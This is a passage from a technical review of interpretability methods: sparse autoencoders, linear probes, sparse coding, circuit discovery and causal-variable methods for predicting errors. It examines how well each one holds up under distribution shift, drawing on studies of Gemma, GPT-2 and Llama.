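The SAE may represent the model correctly here. Gemma could have one direction for the English phrase and others for its translations, in which case only the feature's name is too broad. But anyone who relied on the name to predict the feature's behavior in French would have been wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes failed because they included irrelevant features. They had another language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then kept only the best. This raised the AUC-ROC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a question-answering task, but didn't help on a third task. These gains are small compared with the drop from familiar to shifted data. The descriptions were also imperfect predictors of performance. The feature ranked last for living rooms was described as being about laboratory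 equipment, but it scored 0.65 in French, about the same as the feature ranked first.

The study's best argument for SAEs comes from mislabelled data. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, one SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. An SAE learns without labels, so it doesn't learn their errors, though finding the right feature still requires labels. Logistic regression could also have exposed the mislabelling, because the sentences where its most confident predictions contradicted the labels were mostly ungrammatical.

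Newer SAE designs improved probing only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same study, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful. The two SAEs for Qwen support this, because their reconstruction scores were a poor indication of how differently they handled refusals.

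### Questions that a model can't answer

A good feature can also exist without anyone finding it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched about 131,000 SAE features of Gemma 2 for ones that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of text passages paired with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. On other SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%.

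They then tried the same features and probes on four other collections. The results below are for layer 31 of the model:

- **IDK**, which has short passages and questions like SQuAD's. A few of the top SAE features matched the linear probe.
- **Equations**, in which an unanswerable problem contains a variable that nobody has defined. Several features and the linear probe did well.
- **Celebrities**, which asks for the age of a named person who may or may not be famous. A few features did fairly well, but the linear probe did badly.
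- **BoolQ**, which has yes-or-no questions. The SAE features did badly.

At layer 20, the features chosen on SQuAD were generally worse, particularly on celebrities. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched that layer again using examples from BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, they found good features for each. So the SAE had learned these features, but the usual procedure of searching on one dataset had missed them. Using several SQuAD features together raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature.

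This result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it may seem. A search that uses labelled celebrity questions could find a feature for famous names, which would separate answerable from unanswerable questions well in that dataset but be unrelated to answerability in general. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that such a feature exists. A team that already has labelled examples from the new conditions could fit a linear probe to them instead.

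The celebrity questions also show that a property can mean different things in different datasets. In SQuAD, "answerable" means that the passage contains the answer. None of the celebrity passages gives anyone's age, so a probe that had learned SQuAD's definition perfectly would classify all of these questions as unanswerable. The probe would appear to have failed, although it would still be measuring the property it was trained to detect.

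Heindrich and colleagues also found that searching for features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make results on the other datasets much worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions pair a passage with a question about a similar passage, so they cover only one way a question can lack an answer.

### New combinations of known concepts

A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions by having concepts share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes and sparse autoencoders can therefore fail when concepts occur together for the first time, even if each concept was common in the training data.

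Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the strengths of a pedestrian, sunshine and snow in an image, each between 0 and 1, with at most two of them present at once. The network has two activations:

y₁ = z₁ − z₃ and y₂ = z₂ − z₃.

Some training images show pedestrians in sunshine and others show snow in sunshine, but none show pedestrians in snow. An engineer wants a probe that detects clearly visible pedestrians, defined as z₁ > 0.5.

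The rule "y₁ is above 0.5" is always right on the training images. With a pedestrian in sunshine, z₃ = 0, so y₁ = z₁. With snow in sunshine, z₁ = 0, so y₁ = −z₃, which is never above zero.

When a pedestrian of strength 0.9 appears on an overcast day with snow of strength 0.6, the activations are y₁ = 0.3 and y₂ = −0.6, and the probe outputs "no pedestrian". If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three-quarters of the clearly visible pedestrians in snow. The network hasn't changed, since a pedestrian still adds the same amount to y₁. Adding pedestrians in snow to the training data would help, but no linear probe could be right every time, because the correct boundary bends where snow appears.

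An SAE could fail in the same way. Its encoder might learn a pedestrian feature, ReLU(y₁), and a snow feature, ReLU(−y₁). Both are exact on the training images. For the pedestrian in snow, they give 0.3 and 0. The two features can never be active together because y₁ can't be both positive and negative.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose sparse coding, which drops the fixed encoder and searches for the best explanation of each input separately. Let W be the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the concepts' directions. For every activation y, an algorithm looks for the h that minimises

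½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

In the example, the strengths that would produce y = (0.3, −0.6) are (0.3 + c, −0.6 + c, c) for some number c. Strengths can't be negative, so c is at least 0.6. The sum of the strengths is 3c − 0.3, which is smallest at c = 0.6. That gives (0.9, 0, 0.6), which is correct even though this combination never occurred in training. The algorithm is slower than an SAE encoder, typically taking between 100 and 300 steps per input instead of one.

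This worked because we knew the true dictionary, W. In experiments with artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned from the data, sparse coding reached 92% when there were up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, most of the learned directions were wrong, and its accuracy fell below the probe's.

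They also kept the SAEs' dictionaries and replaced only the encoders with the step-by-step search. For most types of SAE, this barely improved the match between recovered and true concepts. Replacing the encoder therefore isn't enough to fix an existing SAE, since its dictionary is usually the larger problem.

The evidence from real language models is thinner. Here is the average accuracy on eight text-classification tasks:

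| Model | SAE features | Linear probe on activations | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.8% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks for Gemma, but it beat a simple linear probe by only about 0.2 percentage points. All of these tests were in-distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, so the failure they describe has not yet been measured in a real language model.

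By one estimate, a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, would need about 920 dimensions for sparse coding to work and about 20,000 for linear readouts. A typical model has 4,096. But the formulas behind these figures leave out unknown constants, so they indicate how the requirements grow, not the point at which a probe fails. Interference between concepts could still be mild, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by only about 1/64. One unfamiliar concept active alongside the probed one would hardly affect the probe's reading, and 100 of equal strength would typically shift it by about 10/64, or 16%. However, models don't place concepts at random, and related ones may overlap much more.

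The near-perfect linear probe for harmful requests also handled what is arguably a new combination, a harmful request inside an unfamiliar jailbreak. Its training data paired harmful requests with four other jailbreaks and included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, which would have made it less likely to rely on any one feature that often accompanies harmful intent. A probe trained on less varied data might have done much worse.

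### Longer inputs and other formats

Smith and colleagues expect that linear probes could already monitor advanced chatbots using little compute. Such a probe would run on inputs of every length and format, and a new length or format can make it fail even on topics covered by its training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues' probes read the activation at the last token. On a task that involved telling human writing from ChatGPT text, one SAE feature reached an AUC-ROC of 0.82, although it mainly responded to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. Logistic regression on the full activation also responded most strongly to punctuation. Deleting trailing spaces before running the probe could therefore make the probe much less accurate. On three tasks about the topics of news articles, another feature scored about 0.99, apparently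 because it tracked text length.

Heindrich and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues on classifiers for questions about bioweapons. In that study, even a mismatch in format between the training data of the model, the SAE and the probe could reduce performance. But SAE features there sometimes transferred well to other languages, unlike the living-room feature, so researchers have to test how a given change affects each feature.

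Length causes a further problem when a probe reads every token and its scores have to be combined. Smith and colleagues generally got the best results by taking the highest value in the prompt. Suppose each harmless token has a chance q of exceeding the alarm threshold. If tokens were independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless text of n tokens would be

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a probe flags a text when any token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token has a 0.0001 chance of doing so. If tokens were independent, the probe would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless texts of 100 tokens and 63% of those of 10,000. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real increase would be slower, but a threshold set on short prompts will still be too low for long conversations. Averaging the scores instead can make the probe miss a harmful sentence in a long document. Twenty tokens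 that score 1 among others that score 0 give an average of 0.2 in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.002 in a text of 10,000.

Kantamneni and colleagues cut their prompts off at 1,024 tokens, which is short compared with many real conversations. A team can correct the probe's false-alarm rate by setting separate thresholds for different lengths, which requires only long harmless texts. The team also needs long harmful texts to measure how many of them the probe still catches.

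## Whether circuits found on one kind of input hold on others

A probe or an SAE feature describes activations at one point in a network. A circuit is a more ambitious explanation that covers which components produce the answer, how they connect, and what each one does. An engineer with a correct circuit could in principle predict the network's behavior on untried inputs. But researchers usually find circuits using inputs in one narrow format, and the survey by Cirillo and colleagues lists poor performance under distribution shift as the limitation of methods that study a network's internals. The tests below all used language models.

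### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

The most studied task is indirect object identification. A model is given the text "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, usually predicts this word. The model consists mainly of 144 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

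Researchers score the answer by its logit difference, ln(P(Mary)/P(John)). A value of 0 means the two names are equally likely, and 2 means "Mary" is about seven times as likely as "John". They then look for the components that produce this difference by swapping activations, as in the earlier example with rain and a vacuum cleaner. The replacement activations come from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names, so that none repeats. If swapping one component's activation changes the logit difference by more than a chosen threshold, the researchers keep the component and test its connections in the same way.

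The swap can also go the other way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

Each swap requires another run of the model. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all of the effects at once from the gradient of the score M with respect to each activation a:

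ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂a) · (ã − a),

where ã is the replacement. This treats the effect as a straight line, so it can miss a component whose effect has levelled off, just as a gradient heat map can miss a bright white line.

### The indirect object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues published the best-known circuit for this task in 2023. According to Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it has 26 heads and 110 connections, and supposedly carries out a simple algorithm: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads divide the work as follows:

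- **Duplicate token heads** respond to the second "John" by looking back at the first.
- **Previous token heads** and **induction heads** detect the repetition by a longer route. The former copy information about "John" to the next word, and the latter use it to find where "John" occurred before.
- **S-inhibition heads** carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces attention to "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
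- **Name mover heads** copy the name that still receives attention, which is "Mary".

### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts add a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Both names now occur twice, so dropping the repeated names leaves nothing to output. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. They tested 200 prompts of each kind on the full model and on the circuit alone, with average activations in place of everything outside the circuit:

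| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model got worse but still gave the right name a higher probability, with odds of about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO. The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, so its share of 259% is a failure of faithfulness, even though it gave the right answers.

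The circuit did so well because of how the test worked. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so only the second "John" had connections to the duplicate token heads that mattered, and the circuit included only those. On DoubleIO prompts, the test replaced the signal from the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit could then detect only the repetition of "John", so it always suppressed that name, which was the wrong answer. One of the S-inhibition heads attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

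In the circuits found for the new prompts, all 26 heads were still important and kept their roles. The DoubleIO circuit needed 10 more connections, which carry information about the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit needed 20. With these connections, the circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The extra connections make the circuits' answers worse. This is correct, because the model itself is less certain on these prompts.

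The list of heads held on the new prompts, but the list of connections was incomplete and the algorithm was wrong as a general description. "Drop any name that occurs twice" was an accurate summary for prompts with one repeated name, where it gives the same answer as a rule that suppresses every repeated name to a different degree. The model's success on DoubleIO, where both names repeat, is consistent with the second rule but not the first. Nainani and colleagues leave to future work the details of how the model chooses between two repeated names, though they found that one previous token head mostly attends to whichever name came first and that the model does better when that name is the right answer.

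The complete reuse of the old circuit is somewhat less striking because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuit by adding connections to the old one, so it had to contain the old one. A separate search over all the model's heads is better evidence, since it identified the same heads as most important. However, the new prompts differed from the old ones by only a sentence or two.

### How the ablation method affects the score

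The circuit's misleading success on DoubleIO came from one choice of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied such choices while keeping the circuit and the task the same. Their score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (model's logit difference).

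Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the indirect object circuit. They replaced whole heads with their averages, except at the word positions where the circuit was supposed to use them. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they made replacements at every word position. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. Miller and colleagues point out that with such scores, Wang's group would have trusted the circuit much less and might have chosen different connections.

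The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Dividing first and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt scores 1,000%. On the real prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average can differ substantially from it on many individual prompts.

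In another experiment, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections transmits only the positions of the letters. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It doesn't count if the test is to swap in its value from another input, which changes nothing because the positions are the same. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes when judged by the zeroing test, but all of them recovered the circuit perfectly when judged by the swapping test.

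A replacement taken from familiar inputs therefore preserves whatever those inputs have in common. For a driving network studied in summer, that could include the signal that the road is darker than the verge. Any component that supplies this signal can drop out of the circuit without lowering the circuit's score, so the engineer won't know to worry about that component when snow changes the signal.

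### Circuits for other variants and tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer more broadly in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested circuits on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit reproduced the model's preference clearly less well than the circuit found on the variant being tested.

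Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions, and one transferred in neither. A circuit failed only if it scored too low, so the original circuit's 129% on DoubleIO would pass. The totals may therefore understate how often a circuit misdescribes the model on another variant.

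Some of the failures were gradual. In one task, the model reads which object is in each box and then must name the contents of one box. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, where 1 is a perfect match with the model. It scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Finding a circuit on a mixture of inputs raises its scores but can hide differences between the circuits for each kind of input. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues' circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, but it was mostly the two separate circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, and 55% only in the one for the boxes. If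 an engineer found one circuit from a mixture of summer and winter frames, a high score in both seasons wouldn't show that the network steers in the same way in both.

Circuits found on different inputs can have different connections even when the network processes those inputs in the same way. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also returned different connections. When a network has several equivalent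 routes, the search has to keep some and discard others, and small differences in the inputs can determine which.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to use two separate rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules. But the shift between common and rare tokens is mild, and the task is simple. Their result is mainly a warning about method. If circuits found on summer and winter images look different, the engineer should run each on the other season's images before concluding that the network works differently in the two seasons. The check must also keep only the connections that the search selected, because keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

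### What would justify applying a circuit to new inputs

In *Position*, published in February 2026, Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about model internals generalise only if researchers state them as causal claims and gather the matching evidence. They distinguish three levels, which apply to the indirect object task as follows:

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
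|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A head's activation predicts which name the model will output | The activation contains information about the answer | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | Swapping the head's activation changes the answer on average | The head influences answers on the tested prompts | Whether other heads could do the same job, and whether the effect holds on other prompts |
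| Counterfactual | On one particular prompt, the answer would have been "John" if the head's activation had been different | A claim about that prompt | Whether the same is true of any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues say that swapping activations usually provides only the second level, because a counterfactual claim also requires a model of what stays fixed. The gap seems smaller for a network with fixed weights and no randomness, because rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced shows exactly what would have happened with that replacement. Choosing a replacement that means what the researcher intends is harder, as Miller and colleagues' results illustrate.

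None of the three levels guarantees that a result applies to new inputs. That takes further assumptions, which causal inference studies under the name transportability. In a simple case, we can sort the inputs into kinds z and let τ(z) be the average effect of ablating a component on inputs of kind z. The average effect under new conditions is then

Σ_z p_new(z) · τ(z),

where p_new(z) is the share of each kind there. Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 2 when the prompt names Mary first and by 1 when it names John first. If half of the test prompts are of each kind, the average effect is 1.5. If 90% of the prompts in use name Mary first, it will be 1.9.

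This calculation assumes that we know the new shares, that every kind of input in the new conditions also occurred in the old ones, and that τ(z) is the same in both. DoubleIO violates the second assumption because no original prompt repeated both names. If we defined the kinds more broadly, for example as "prompts with two names", every new prompt would match an old one, but τ(z) might differ between old and new prompts of the same kind. Defining them more narrowly could leave new inputs without an old match, and if each exact input were its own kind, no new input would have one.

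Joshi and colleagues don't provide a procedure for choosing the kinds. They leave open whether such criteria could predict where a change to a model will generalise, and acknowledge that their framework has yet to be tested on future failures. Applying a circuit to a different model is a separate problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests comparing, among other things, where components are located and when they emerge in training.

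### A steering circuit found in sunshine

The same reasoning can be tried on a hypothetical steering network with three components. P measures the distance p to the painted line on the right, D measures the distance d to the edge of the dark surface, and V outputs v = 1 if paint is visible and 0 if it isn't. The network steers by

θ = k(vp + (1 − v)d − 1.5).

All of the available images show marked roads in sunshine, so v = 1 and p = d throughout. P and D therefore both predict the steering perfectly, and neither observation nor a heat map can tell them apart. Intervention can, because swapping in P's activation from another frame changes the steering, while swapping in D's doesn't. This works only if the network keeps the two measurements in separate components.

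Ablating V also has no effect. Replacing it with its average or its value from another sunny frame leaves it at 1. Setting it to zero makes the network use d instead of p, but the two are equal on sunny frames. The search therefore discards D and V, leaving a circuit that runs from P straight to the steering and matches the network on every sunny frame.

When snow covers the paint, v becomes 0 and the network steers by D. If the car is centred on the tyre tracks described earlier, the outer edge of the right-hand track is 0.9 metres away, so θ = −0.6k and the car steers left. If an engineer ran the circuit alone, V would still be fixed at 1, its average in sunny conditions. If P wrongly detected the ridge between the tracks as a line, p would be 0 and the circuit would give θ = −1.5k, which is 250% of the network's response. The indirect object circuit scored 259% on TripleIO for much the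 same reason, since in both cases the ablation fixed a signal at a value typical only of the old inputs.

The engineer could have anticipated this problem without any snowy images. The sunny recordings support the claim that P controls the steering when paint is visible. Snow hides the paint, and the recordings contain no frames without visible paint, so there is no τ(z) for such frames. Frames from a sunny road without markings would fill this gap. Swapping D's activation on those frames would change the steering, while swapping P's would not, and a new search could find all three components.

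That circuit would have the right connections for snow, but an engineer still might not be able to use it to predict where the car goes. On an unmarked summer road, D detects the edge of the asphalt. An engineer who concluded that D always detects the road's edge would expect the car to drive safely in snow, but it would move 60 cm to the left of the tracks. To predict this, the engineer would have to know what D measures on a white road with two dark bands, which requires testing D on at least an edited picture of such a road.

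## Predicting from internal variables whether an answer will be right

An engineer with a complete and correct circuit could work out where the car would go in snow. Predicting only whether the network's output will be right is less ambitious, but it would often be enough, because the car could slow down or alert the driver whenever an error was predicted. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this with language models.

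The task is to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a new question is right, without access to the correct answer. The method may learn from a verified set of familiar questions whose answers somebody has already checked. It must then score answers to questions of a new kind, and Huang and colleagues judge these scores by their AUC-ROC.

Two standard methods predict whether a model's answer will be right. One uses the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. The other trains a linear probe on activations labelled "right answer" or "wrong answer", usually taken at the last token of the prompt. Both can pick up signs that accompany right answers only on familiar questions. Huang and colleagues instead look for a causal variable, a quantity inside the model that predictably changes the output when altered, and check whether it still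 works normally on a new question.

### Locating a causal variable by swapping activations

The search starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For example, to decide whether a price lies in a given range, a model might check the price against the lower and upper limits and answer "yes" if both checks succeed. This hypothesis has two true-or-false variables, one for each check.

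The circuit studies swapped the activations of whole components. A variable may not have a component of its own, so Huang and colleagues use Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to swap. Let h_b be the activation for one question, the base, and h_s the activation at the same layer for another, the source. Let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new activation is

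h′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b).

This replaces the part of h_b that lies along the columns of R with the matching part of h_s and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along R, and the source activation (−3, 1) has a component of −1. The swap subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the base, which gives (0.2, −1.4). This result has a component of −1 along R and the same component as the base at right angles to R. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same operation as rotating both activations, swapping some of the coordinates, and rotating back.

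The model then continues its run from h′. Training adjusts R, but not the model's weights, so that the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If the base question fails only the lower check and the source question passes it, swapping in the source's result for that check should change "no" to "yes". Huang and colleagues trained each R on 10,000 pairs of questions the model had answered correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

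A swapped activation is a mixture that no real question produced, so it might disrupt the model the way a black square disrupts an image classifier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked this for swaps and similar changes in the language model Gemma 3. The altered activations had nearly the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99), and their lengths were within about 10% of the original lengths. Changes at the next token moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore doesn't explain those results, though larger swaps in other models could still disrupt them.

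### Counterfactual simulation on a price question

Once R is known, counterfactual simulation uses the new question as the source and inserts its variables into questions from the verified set. In the price task, the model learns nothing new. It only has to answer questions such as "Does the following item cost between ₤5.50 and ₤8.50? Item: ₤7.25", where the verified questions used dollars. Suppose it answers "yes". The procedure is as follows:

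1. Save the parts of the activations that hold the lower and upper checks. If the hypothesis is right, a "yes" means that both should be true.
2. Take a verified question that failed only the lower check, such as whether an item at $4 costs between $6 and $9. The model answered "no".
3. Run that question again with the lower check from the lira question. The hypothesis now predicts "yes", because both checks should be true.
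4. Take a verified question that failed only the upper check, such as whether an item at $8 costs between $2 and $5, and swap in the upper check from the lira question. The hypothesis again predicts "yes".
5. Repeat both swaps with other verified questions and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

With k swaps, the score is

(1/k) Σᵢ [answer after swap i = predicted answer i],

where each bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The verified questions differ in everything except the variable under test, so the score measures how reliably that variable determines the answer by itself.

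With ten swaps per check, the lower check for the item at ₤7.25 might produce the predicted answer ten times and the upper check nine times, for a score of 19/20, or 0.95. The model might also wrongly answer "yes" for an item at ₤8.75. If the upper check for that item is in an unclear state, it might produce "yes" only four times out of ten. With ten from the lower check, the score is then 14/20, or 0.70, so the method correctly ranks the first answer above the second.

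The method works here because the model's error left the variable in an unclear state. If the model had firmly computed that 8.75 is less than 8.50, every swap would have produced "yes", and the wrong answer would have scored as high as a right one.

A "no" is harder to score because either check could have failed. Huang and colleagues also observed that when the lower check fails, the model seems to answer "no" without using the upper one.

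For a task about names, Huang and colleagues write that they infer the predicted value from either the test question or the model's output. Only the output is suitable when nobody knows the right answer, because anyone who can compute the variables from the question can also compute the answer.

### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation runs the model once more for every swap. Value probing avoids this cost. It trains a linear classifier on verified questions to predict the variable's value, such as "true" or "false", from the part of the activation along R. On a new question, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

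score = maxᵢ p(vᵢ | Rᵀh).

Unlike a correctness probe, a value probe can be trained without examples of wrong answers. Using it to predict errors requires assuming that the model is more likely to be wrong when its activation falls between the values.

Suppose the activation is usually near 2 when the check is true and near −2 when it is false, and the classifier gives "true" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) at activation z. An activation of 2 scores 0.98, while 0.1 scores only 0.55. An activation of 9 scores almost exactly 1, even though no verified question produced an activation close to 9. Running the rest of the model, as counterfactual simulation does, might show that the model doesn't respond to 9 as "true". A value probe can't detect this because its score depends only on how far the activation is from the boundary between the values.

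### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta released in 2024. They used five tasks:

- **Prices:** decide whether a price is in a range.
- **Names:** output the name that isn't repeated, as in the indirect object task.
- **Cities:** give the country of a city, after an example or two.
- **Exam questions:** choose one of four options, with questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects.
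- **Harry Potter:** follow an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked which book a passage is from.

Each task had two shifts, which changed the form of the question but not the rule for answering it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) here means unlike the verified set, and the model may still have seen plenty of similar text in training. For instance, the names in the Chinese version belonged to well-known ancient poets.

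Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 1,024 in total for most tasks and 512 for Harry Potter. The results below are averages over three random data splits. "Confidence" is based on the first tokens of the answer. "Best alternative" is the highest score from any confidence measure or from a probe chosen without regard to causal variables.

| Shift | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Last-token probe | Best alternative |
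|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Prices, typos | 96% → 80% | 0.875 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Names, in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Names, reworded question | 98% → 71% | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.749 |
| Cities, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.908 |
| Cities, different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
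| Exam, new option symbols | 65% → 60% | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Exam, distracting fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.931 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.739 |
| Average | | 0.862 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.798 |

The Chinese names gave the most striking result. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on familiar names, so it lost almost nothing when the language changed. This makes sense because the variable it tests is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence, which means the same thing whatever language the names are in. The method inserts that position into an English sentence and checks whether the model outputs the name in that position.

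The large gap between the methods was hard to predict from their scores on familiar questions. On those questions, the last-token probe averaged 0.88 over the five tasks, against 0.90 for counterfactual simulation, and it scored higher on prices, exam questions and Harry Potter. A team choosing a method by these scores would have picked the probe for those three tasks, but the probe's score on price questions fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency sign was new.

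Another experiment with cities varied the size of the shift by changing the country that both examples in the prompt came from. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence scored up to 0.933, about the same as counterfactual simulation at 0.932. With cities in Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and confidence scored at most 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. These last two scores also appear in the main results beside an accuracy of 78%, so either the 72% or the 78% is probably a mistake.

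### How large the gain is

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. This appears to mean a gain of about 0.14 in AUC-ROC over first-token confidence, since it matches the gap between 0.862 and 0.723 in the table.

Compared with the best alternative for each shift, the average lead is only 0.064, and the shifts to a new currency sign and to Chinese names account for about 70% of it. This comparison is a bit harsh, since a team wouldn't know in advance which alternative would do best, but it shows how uneven the gain is. The lead averages 0.139 on the four shifts in the price and name tasks, where earlier research had worked out the mechanism. It averages slightly below zero on the four shifts in the exam and Harry Potter tasks, where Huang and colleagues knew only part of the mechanism.

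Counterfactual simulation scored below another method on two of these four. With the option symbols changed from A, B, C and D to Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, it scored 0.765 and the last-token probe scored 0.784. That probe wasn't purely non-causal, though, because the causal variable in the exam task is also at the last token. With longer Harry Potter passages, counterfactual simulation scored 0.860 and confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931. Some of counterfactual simulation's leads were also small compared with the variation between splits. On reworded Harry Potter questions it led by 0.033, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.056.

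Some of the benefit comes simply from knowing where in the model to look. Here is the average over the ten shifts for each way of using the internal variables:

| Method | Average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing parsed answers | 0.862 |
| Counterfactual simulation, using the probability of the first tokens | 0.810 |
| Correctness probe at the causal variable | 0.781 |
| Value probing | 0.745 |
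| Correctness probe at the last token | 0.714 |

Placing an ordinary probe at the causal variable raised its score from 0.714 to 0.781. The swaps raised the score further, but the best version also needed someone to specify which words count as which answer. Without that specification, the score on the new currency sign was 0.624, no better than predicting from confidence.

Value probing did worst on the name and city tasks. It scored only 0.611 on Chinese names, possibly because the activations moved to a region where the classifier's boundary no longer matched the model's behaviour. For cities, it scored only 0.603 even on familiar questions. The variable there is the country, which had 158 possible values in the data. With about 1,000 correctly answered training questions, the classifier had six or seven examples per country on average, which may not have been enough.

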